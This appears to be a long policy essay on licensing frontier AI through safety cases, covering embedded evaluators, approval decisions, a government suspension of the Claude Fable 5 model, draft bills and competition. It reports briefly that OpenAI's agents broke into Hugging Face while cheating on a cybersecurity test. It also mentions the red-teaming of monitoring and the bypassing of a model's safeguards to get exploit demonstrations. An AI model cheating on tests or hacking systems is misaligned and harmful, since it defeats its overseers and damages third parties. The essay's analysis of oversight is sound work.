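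In Gujarat, a 20% sample frightened auditors because they filed reports on many plants. With four or five developers, a regulator that rechecked one case in five might recheck one a year, so it would do better to repeat part of the work in every case. Suppose a case rests on 50 test results and the assessor has wrongly confirmed three of them. A second team that repeats ten at random has a chance of

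1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 50%

of finding at least one. If it repeats 25, the chance rises to about 88%.

Accuracy bonuses work for test scores because a second team can repeat the measurement, as the colleges did with factory chimneys. Nobody can measure the chance that an AI system escapes control, so paying assessors to match a second team's estimate would reward them for guessing what other assessors think and penalize anyone who had noticed something new. The bonuses should therefore apply only to the measurable parts of a safety case.

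The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure smoke and wastewater, and they misreported because it was profitable. An AI assessor, by contrast, may be completely honest and still approve a bad argument because nobody in the field has thought of the flaw. Better incentives won't fix that, but they would make it easier to tell ignorance from favouritism, which is hard while companies choose their own reviewers. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could shut plants down. An honest report on an AI company won't have a comparable effect unless somebody can act on it.

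### Resident inspectors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two to a site. They have offices there, can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, and talk to the operators every day. The commission forbids them to own shares in the companies it regulates and reassigns them after at most about seven years. The industry pays for most of this through fees, but the money goes to the commission's budget, much like the central fund in Gujarat, and an operator can't withhold it because of a bad report.

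Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss a serious hazard. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The damage had been growing for years while resident inspectors were on site. The commission's inspector general later found that the commission had let the plant put off the inspection that exposed the hole, largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

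The FAA relies much more on the companies it regulates. It lets some manufacturers choose employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Its flight-control software could push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

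In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee later found that several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and it found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person the company selects for this role and banned managers from interfering with their work.

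The Boeing employees and the nuclear inspectors both work inside the company every day, but they differ in who hires them and who can end their careers. The Boeing employees had plenty of expertise, and it did not make up for their dependence on Boeing. An AI regulator should take evidence from developers' own safety teams but have somebody else judge the case. It will be tempted to follow the FAA's approach instead, because those teams understand the models best.

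### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that he wanted them to have the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

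As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in their negotiations, according to people who spoke to Reuters. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, or barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

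Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, was also awkward. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since the previous December. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against this kind of tie. Faculty may do good work, but if it angered Anthropic, it would risk more than a few months' fees.

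The agreement with METR came later in October and is much stronger. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. The article compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place permanently in large banks.

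The embedded team still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on architecture is a loss because METR's report on four companies last spring relied on architectural details to show that the best models had to write out long chains of reasoning. If Anthropic adopts a design that removes this need, the team may have to see the architecture to find out.

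METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest need its approval to publish, while those in the middle tier do not. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Starting newcomers there is understandable for security reasons, but it also means that an evaluator has to keep Anthropic happy to be promoted.

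METR has already published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. It rejected part of the company's February risk report after seeing five passages that Anthropic had redacted and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This record is a good reason to trust METR but a weaker reason to trust the arrangement, because Anthropic picked METR and could pick someone else next year, whereas a bank can't replace its examiners.

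### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had let outsiders in before, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, documented the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they were given two days on site, later extended to six, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong. In October METR reported on a longer exercise, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several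 new weaknesses.

On 16 November OpenAI announced four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company presented them as partly fulfilling the White House accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
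| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to model versions and records from that run. METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

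This is less access than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides on every request for further access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth. OpenAI says assessors can ask for more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones calls the programme far from independent. Its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

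Limits on publication differ between assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of a safety report, but it also lets OpenAI suppress an accurate account that only its staff can give. Apollo may still say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

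Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A hold point before internal deployment would cover these models, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the riskiest ones. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. Under a safety-case rule, the approval body would have to receive the same unredacted report.

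thezvi notices a larger gap, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments. He still thinks the choices are good and the work worth doing, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access for early 2027. As of December, then, METR's position at Anthropic resembles a resident inspector's in what it can see, and OpenAI's assessors are closer to consultants on a fixed project. None of them can stop anything.

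### Employees and reviewers who object

Reviewers depend on employees willing to tell them what the documents leave out. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, later reviews will suffer even if OpenAI's account is correct.

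OpenAI's policy bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns and confirms their right to report to government agencies, but METR and Apollo are not government agencies. A law could close this gap by giving employees who talk to a licensed assessor the same protection as those who talk to a regulator, and by letting them do so without their employer's knowledge. The assessor's duty of confidentiality would still protect the company's secrets.

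Reviewers also need protection from their own organisations. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a formal dissent, and a panel that wasn't involved in the decision has to examine the dissent. An approval body for AI could do the same and attach any unresolved dissent to its published decision. If one of five assessors thinks the others have missed a way for the model to escape, the official who signs the approval should have to answer that assessor in writing.

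## What happens when a case is refused, and what the law now allows

After reading the assessors' reports, including any dissent, an official can do more than approve or reject the case. The law should list the possible decisions, because each has different consequences for the model and the company.

### Five possible decisions

The approval body can accept the case as it stands, accept it with conditions, send it back, refuse it, or suspend a permission it gave earlier.

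Conditions are useful when the evidence supports a smaller step than the company asked for. The imaginary company that wanted 500 engineers to use its coding model for three months might get permission for 50 engineers to use it for two weeks, after which assessors would read the logs. Each condition has to be precise enough for an inspector to check, such as "a person reviews every flagged session within an hour" rather than "improve monitoring".

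The approval body sends a case back when the company could repair the argument without changing the model. METR's objections to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report were of this kind. The body refuses a case when the system or the plan has to change. A body that wants to avoid an appeal could keep returning a case without ever formally refusing it, so the law might allow at most two returns and require the body to list every fault it knows of when it first returns the case.

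If the body refuses permission for pretraining, the company has idle chips but no model, whereas a company refused permission for release still has the finished weights. A decision to refuse release should therefore state who may keep using the model, how the company must guard the weights, and what evidence would justify a new application. Banning all work with the model would stop researchers from collecting that evidence, but banning only its release would let the company automate its research with a model that is too dangerous for the public.

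Suspension is for evidence that emerges after a safety case is accepted. Officials may have to act within hours, before anyone has analysed the problem properly, so an emergency order should be easy to issue and quick to expire. It might lapse after 14 days unless the approval body justifies it in full. Under a safety-case rule, the company would then have to show that its original argument still holds. Some members of Congress want a power like this. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

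A company should be able to appeal against a refusal or a suspension, but the model should stay off in the meantime, or every refused company would appeal to keep its model running. The appeal therefore has to be fast, because if a model stays competitive for six months, a 90-day appeal would take up half that time. A small standing panel of judges and engineers could read the secret parts of the safety case in a closed session. The panel would check whether the approval body had followed its published standard and addressed the company's evidence, but would leave the judgement about risk to the approval body.

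### When the reviewer is late

American officials have so far considered short deadlines. The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners get it. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Reviewers would often fail to judge a full safety case within 30 days, so the law has to specify what happens when they miss the deadline.

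If the reviewer misses its deadline, the law could treat the safety case as approved. American merger law works this way. The companies notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may go ahead if the agencies neither object nor ask for more information. This rule protects companies from a slow or obstructive office, but it also gives them a reason to file a very long safety case just before a holiday. Reviewers also take longest over the cases that are hardest to judge, so the models approved by default would tend to be the most doubtful ones.

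The other answer is to treat silence as refusal. This prevents a dangerous model from being approved just because a reviewer was ill or overworked. But it lets officials block a model by doing nothing, and the company has no reasons to appeal against. An understaffed body would also stop the whole industry without anyone deciding to.

The choice depends on how the cost of waiting compares with the possible harm. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a company and its customers $20 million a day, or $600 million in total, and that a disaster would cost $100 billion. Letting the model through is then the cheaper mistake only if the chance of disaster is below

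$600 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.6%.

For a minor update to a model that assessors know well, the chance is probably far lower than that. For a large training run or a first use in automated research, nobody could be so confident before the review is finished. So a sensible law would treat silence as consent for small changes and as refusal for the main hold points.

A safety-case law would also need a remedy for delay. American courts can already order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed. The law could let a company seek such an order after a fixed number of days. The judge would set a date by which the approval body must decide, but would not order it to approve the case. Days the company spends answering the body's questions should not count, since otherwise it could use up the time by answering slowly.

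Deadlines can do harm even when reviewers meet them. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding is right, hurried reviewers tend to approve, and an approval body should be able to extend its deadline once if it publishes the reason.

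### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government had no such procedure in 2026, but it still stopped a frontier model. Trump's June order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The order does not provide for the government to accept or refuse anything, and one clause states that its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing.

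The framework was due around 1 August. Events overtook it within ten days:

- On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.
- On 12 June, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its demand that the company apply for a licence, "until further notice", before exporting either model or giving any foreigner access. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
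- On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.
- On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that it did nothing for Fable 5.
- On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored access the next day.

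The first letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was an export regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence because military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain a product. According to Freifeld, Lutnick cited that danger, but Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

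Both grounds are open to challenge. Export law covers the transfer of technology, and a Fable 5 user receives only answers, not the weights or the code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply, that a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers to vast numbers of questions, a practice Anthropic itself has warned about. But the same regulations exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can take it apart, so the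 mere possibility of copying has not counted before. The government lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, so the court may never have to rule on whether they were legal.

The Center for American Progress calls the order a stark contradiction of Trump's promise not to create a licensing requirement. It was a contradiction politically, but the order and the promise can be legally compatible. The clause in the June order only prevents its own section from being read as authorising licensing, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already had. The June order therefore did not guarantee companies that they would be free from licensing.

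The technical reason for the suspension also looks weak, at least on Anthropic's account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government also had a reason to worry more about Fable 5 than about a weaker model with the same flaw, since a better way around the safeguards might have exposed the abilities of the underlying Mythos 5.

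Before lifting the controls, the government worked with Anthropic on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Nobody published a standard that the old safeguards had failed or that the new ones met. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, according to S&amp;P Global (2026). *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also called the episode a step towards objective standards for the whole government.

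The White House accord of 29 September returned to voluntary commitments and gives no outsider the power of refusal. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued, according to InfoCom, that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public. A company in late 2026 could therefore release a model without asking anyone, and the Commerce Department could try to use export law again if it objected to the result. LawAI, a legal think tank, concluded that Congress urgently needs to pass a statute, whether or not the decision on Fable 5 was wise.

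### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft proposal that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The proposal would make explicit the government's power to stop a model and attach conditions to that power.

Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each large developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department. An evaluator who noticed the danger in the second week of an 11-week study would therefore have no deadline for reporting it until the study ended.

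The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, if it could show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. No other agency or official could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model.

This is a long way from a duty to prove safety first. The company would have to test its models and publish safety plans, but it would not have to persuade anyone before going ahead. To stop a dangerous model, several people would have to get it right in turn. Suppose the evaluators have an 80% chance of spotting the danger, the department then has a 70% chance of going to court, and the judge has a 70% chance of agreeing. The government would stop the model

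0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 39%

of the time. The figures are invented, but any chain like this is weaker than its weakest link unless all the other links are certain to hold. Under a safety-case rule a failure at any of these points would leave the model switched off, because the company would still lack permission.

As press accounts describe it, the draft also sets no clear minimum for how likely the harm must be. A judge could take "imminent" to mean that disaster is nearly certain. A court might then be unable to act on an evaluator's estimate of a 5% chance, although most people would think that risk far too high.

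The October draft's list of dangers is shorter than Anthropic's own. The policy framework the company published in June had a fourth category, AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026), which the draft doesn't make a ground for blocking a model. The government could intervene if automated research produced a model that escaped, but by then it might be too late.

Safety campaigners attacked the draft within days. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. He has a point, because in June Lutnick needed only a letter. But his comparison assumes the letter was lawful. If a court would have struck it down, the draft gives the government a narrow power it doesn't yet have. As the only company to have received such a letter, Anthropic had good reason to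 want a judge involved, but it was also writing the rules for its own industry.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI is more worried about the evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, because they would only have to register, not obtain a licence. The experience with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports him. Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done. He preferred the rival FRONTIER Act, the House bill under which the government would license assessors and could halt a deployment itself. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, adds that this bill would set up a public register of the largest developers and have Congress's audit office check every year whether the auditors were still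 independent.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, calling the wording "not precise enough". On 30 November, Amodei published an outline that went much further. Besides the tests and waiting period described earlier, he proposed that the government should be able to block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching safeguards. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the federal ones would still be liable for harm it caused. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, describes the blocking power as a bar on training or deployment unless safety standards are met. This would be close to a safety-case rule if the company had to show that it met the standards, but if the government had to show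 that it didn't, the outline would keep the main weakness of the October draft.

Other members of Congress want to go further. Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence, however strong a company's safety case.

### California, New York, Europe and Britain

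While Congress debated, other governments passed laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. This would require a company to explain its policy but still let it decide whether to proceed.

| Rules | Anything like a safety case? | Internal models? | Power to stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published framework, and a report on each new model | Yes, through summaries of the risk from internal use | No |
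| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Yes, in the framework | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, a written justification that the risk is acceptable | Partly | Power over sale, but hardly over training |
| Britain | No | Only if the company agrees | No |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report summarising their risk assessment with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the danger from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law therefore covers unreleased models, which many proposals don't. But the office can't order a developer to stop if a summary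 is worrying. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties.

California's SB 53 requires companies to write about risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft borrows these numbers to set roughly what the government has to prove, which makes the threshold quite protective of companies, whereas in SB 53 it is quite demanding of them.

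New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed approval in advance, and the state would have had to prove the risk in court, but some releases would have been illegal. The governor and legislature then agreed to replace most of the text with language modelled on California's law, and dropped the ban. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. Illinois has gone further on audits, but it also doesn't require approval before release.

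The European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. Under the AI Act, companies must assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this group. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign prepare a report on each model, explaining in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed, and under what conditions the argument would no longer hold. These reports cover the scope, objective, argument and evidence found in a safety case, though the code doesn't require companies to combine them into one structured argument.

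The EU's AI Office receives this report at about the time the model goes on sale, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the European Commission later has serious and well-founded concerns, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission gained these powers in August 2026. So the company writes something like a safety case, but can sell the model unless the Commission objects.

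European law only partly covers models that companies use internally. A company must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold for computing power, which can happen before release, and signatories to the code are expected to assess risk throughout development. But the act excludes research and development on models before they go on the market. A developer that kept a model to itself to automate its research could argue that most of the act did not apply. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then satisfy the Commission in some other way.

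Britain relies on AI companies to consent to testing. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before and after release. The AI Security Institute has since built one of the strongest testing teams in any government, and it was among the groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the institute can't demand access to a model, insist on more time or block a release. If it finds a serious fault, the company decides how to respond, and a company can offer less access if it expects a bad result.

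In the Fable 5 affair, British users lost access to a model that a British agency had helped test. The cause was a letter from Washington, reportedly based on a report by a private American company. Voluntary testing gave Britain some knowledge of the risk but no say in the decision. A British law could require approval before a model is sold or trained in Britain, but it could not stop a company from training one in Texas.

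### A refusal aimed at one company

Whoever can refuse a safety case can use that power to hurt a company. The AI Futures Project admits that its favoured scheme, a legal limit on estimated risk, is easier to abuse in this way than a uniform rule about computing power. If every developer must reserve the same share of its chips for customers, a government can't use the rule to punish one developer. A company might still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but investigators could catch this fairly easily by checking whether the chips had been serving customers. When an assessor puts one company's risk at 1.2% and another's at 0.9%, nobody can prove that the judgement was biased.

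Anthropic's treatment in 2026 shows why people worry. The Pentagon banned its models in February. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that in June the company was on one government list as too dangerous for officials to use and on another as too dangerous for foreigners. Each decision could have a good reason, but a company in that position will naturally suspect that officials are looking for pretexts, and without a published standard it can't find out whether they are.

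Some evidence counts against favouritism. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A government trying to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to slow down its main rival. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order afterwards. If GPT-5.5 could do what alarmed the government about Fable 5, officials should at least have explained why they left GPT-5.5 on the market. The record is compatible with favouritism, honest alarm or improvisation. I doubt a court could tell which explanation is right either, so the procedure has to make them easier to distinguish.

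The most useful safeguard would require the official, before stopping a model, to name any other model on the market with the same weakness and explain why it could stay. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that could help with this comparison. It scores a method of getting round a model's safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The method used on Fable 5 would have scored low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were right. The regulator should own the final version, since the companies drafting it will also be judged by it.

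Anthropic has also asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with the same rules for every developer. A time limit on emergency orders would also help. If the June order had been set to lapse after 14 days unless the department justified it in writing, officials would have had to give their reasons by 26 June. Instead, they sent a second letter that day with exemptions for selected partners.

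Uniform rules are a partial alternative, though officials can design them to hurt a particular company. Suppose one developer already uses 75% of its computing power to serve customers and another uses 40%. A 70% minimum would require no change from the first but would halve the share the second has left for everything else, from 60% to 30%. Congress could reduce the risk of such targeting by setting these numbers itself, well before anyone knows which company will be ahead.

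An approval body can also show favouritism by accepting a weak case. Appeals by companies won't correct this, because the favoured company won't complain and its rivals can't read the file. Any assessor who dissented from an acceptance should therefore be able to refer it to the appeal panel, with the model on hold until the panel decides.

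## How companies keep competing under the rule

An approval body can treat every company fairly and still change which one reaches the market first, because reviews take time and frontier developers are often only months apart. The rule should therefore leave companies with a reason to compete, preferably over who can show that a model is safe.

### Why no company slows down alone

Suppose two companies could each spend three more months checking a new model. If only one does, the other takes its customers, and the careful company has less money for its next model and the safety work on it. If both do, neither gains on the other, and both might prefer that outcome. But neither can count on its rival to wait, so both skip the checks. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) mentions a July statement in which senior employees of several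 leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

Public appeals have not overcome the competitive pressure on AI companies. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months, but no company did. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

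When a rule binds all the rivals, a company no longer loses ground by checking, because its competitors have to check too. The rule also makes safety research more profitable. Without it, a better way to prove that a monitor works mostly protects people outside the company, but under the rule the same discovery might also get the model approved a month sooner. If delay costs $20 million a day, as in the earlier example, that month is worth $600 million.

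But the reward goes to whichever company satisfies the approval body first, so it promotes safety only if the body is hard to fool. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a compulsory risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework to comply with California's law and a separate one as its own policy.

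Amodei (2026) thinks competition can reward safety even without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few messages, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that rivals end up copying the race to build superintelligence along with the good practices. Pressure from recruits probably works for cheap, visible practices, but it's unlikely to persuade a rival to leave a finished model unused for three months.

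The rule also differs from an earlier proposal to slow all companies down. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that when one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, every other company should stop work on similar models too. This would give each company a reason to help its rivals pass. But the paper also noted that a company might trigger a pause to catch up if it was behind, or to hold the others back if it was ahead. Under a safety-case rule, each company waits only for its own case, so none can stop a rival by failing a test. But each company also has less reason to share what it knows about safety.

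### What review does to a four-month lead

Suppose Company A finishes a model four months before Company B finishes a comparable one. If every review takes three months, both releases are delayed by three months and A keeps its four-month lead.

Now suppose that A used a new training method, and nobody has accepted a safety case for anything like it. The assessors need five months. B has used a similar method, has read the public outline of A's argument, and files the same argument in month 4. Because the assessors have nearly finished the difficult part, B's review takes one month, and the approval body accepts both cases in month 5. A's lead is now

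4 + 1 − 5 = 0 months.

B can't overtake A while it depends on A's argument, because the body has to accept that argument first. But a company with a conventional model and a long-accepted argument could overtake A. If its review also took one month and A's took six, it would reach the market a month before A.

A can anticipate this, so it may wait for another company to file the first case of a new kind, or choose a familiar design that will get through review quickly. Familiar designs do have the advantage that reviewers understand them better. But a new method may be safer, and the rule would then discourage the improvement it was supposed to reward. The AI Futures Project hopes that regulation based on risk would lead companies to adopt safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient. Slow reviews of unfamiliar methods would make that less likely.

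A isn't entitled to keep its lead, and customers benefit when B reaches the market sooner. But if the first company always pays to develop the safety argument and then loses its advantage, few companies will choose to go first.

The easiest remedy is for the approval body to publish its acceptance criteria, so that A can collect the right evidence during training. If this cuts A's review from five months to three, A keeps two months of its lead. However, criteria based on one company's case can reveal how that company built its model. For example, rivals could learn something about the architecture from a criterion about models that can't reason at length without writing their reasoning down. To stop companies from training their models to pass, Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping test data and parts of the method private, so the body could publish only a list of the kinds of evidence it wants.

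The law could also reward A for going first. Giving A exclusive use of the argument for a period would protect its investment, but it would keep a good safety method from everybody else. It would be better to let other companies use the argument if they offer to pay A, as American pesticide law does with test data. Under that law, a later applicant can rely on an earlier company's data if it offers to pay, and an arbitrator can set the sum if they disagree. If B had to approach A about payment, A would learn that B was about to file for a similar model, so the approval body should collect the money itself and tell A only after B's release.

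Assessors could also begin reviewing A's argument while the model is still in training. If they did three of the five months' work before A filed, A would keep three months of its lead. But A would have to hand over its plans earlier, when a leak would do the most damage. Assessors who helped shape an argument may also be reluctant to reject it, which is why Britain's nuclear regulator gives no formal feedback on early drafts.

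Separate review teams, which protect secrets, would partly remove B's shortcut, because B's assessors would have to work through the argument again. A would keep more of its lead, but assessors would do the same work twice.

### Limits on computing power instead of safety cases

A government could avoid unequal reviews by using a rule that needs no review. The AI Futures Project's alternatives to safety cases are minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and an age limit on the models that companies use for AI research.

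| Rule | Ease of checking | How well it targets risk | Effect on a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of computing power for customers | Fairly easy | Poorly | No delay from review |
| 25% for published safety research | Fairly easy | Partly, through the research | No delay from review |
| Nine-month age limit | Harder | Better when AI is improving fast | Preserved |
| Safety cases | Hardest | Best, if assessors are competent | Can disappear |

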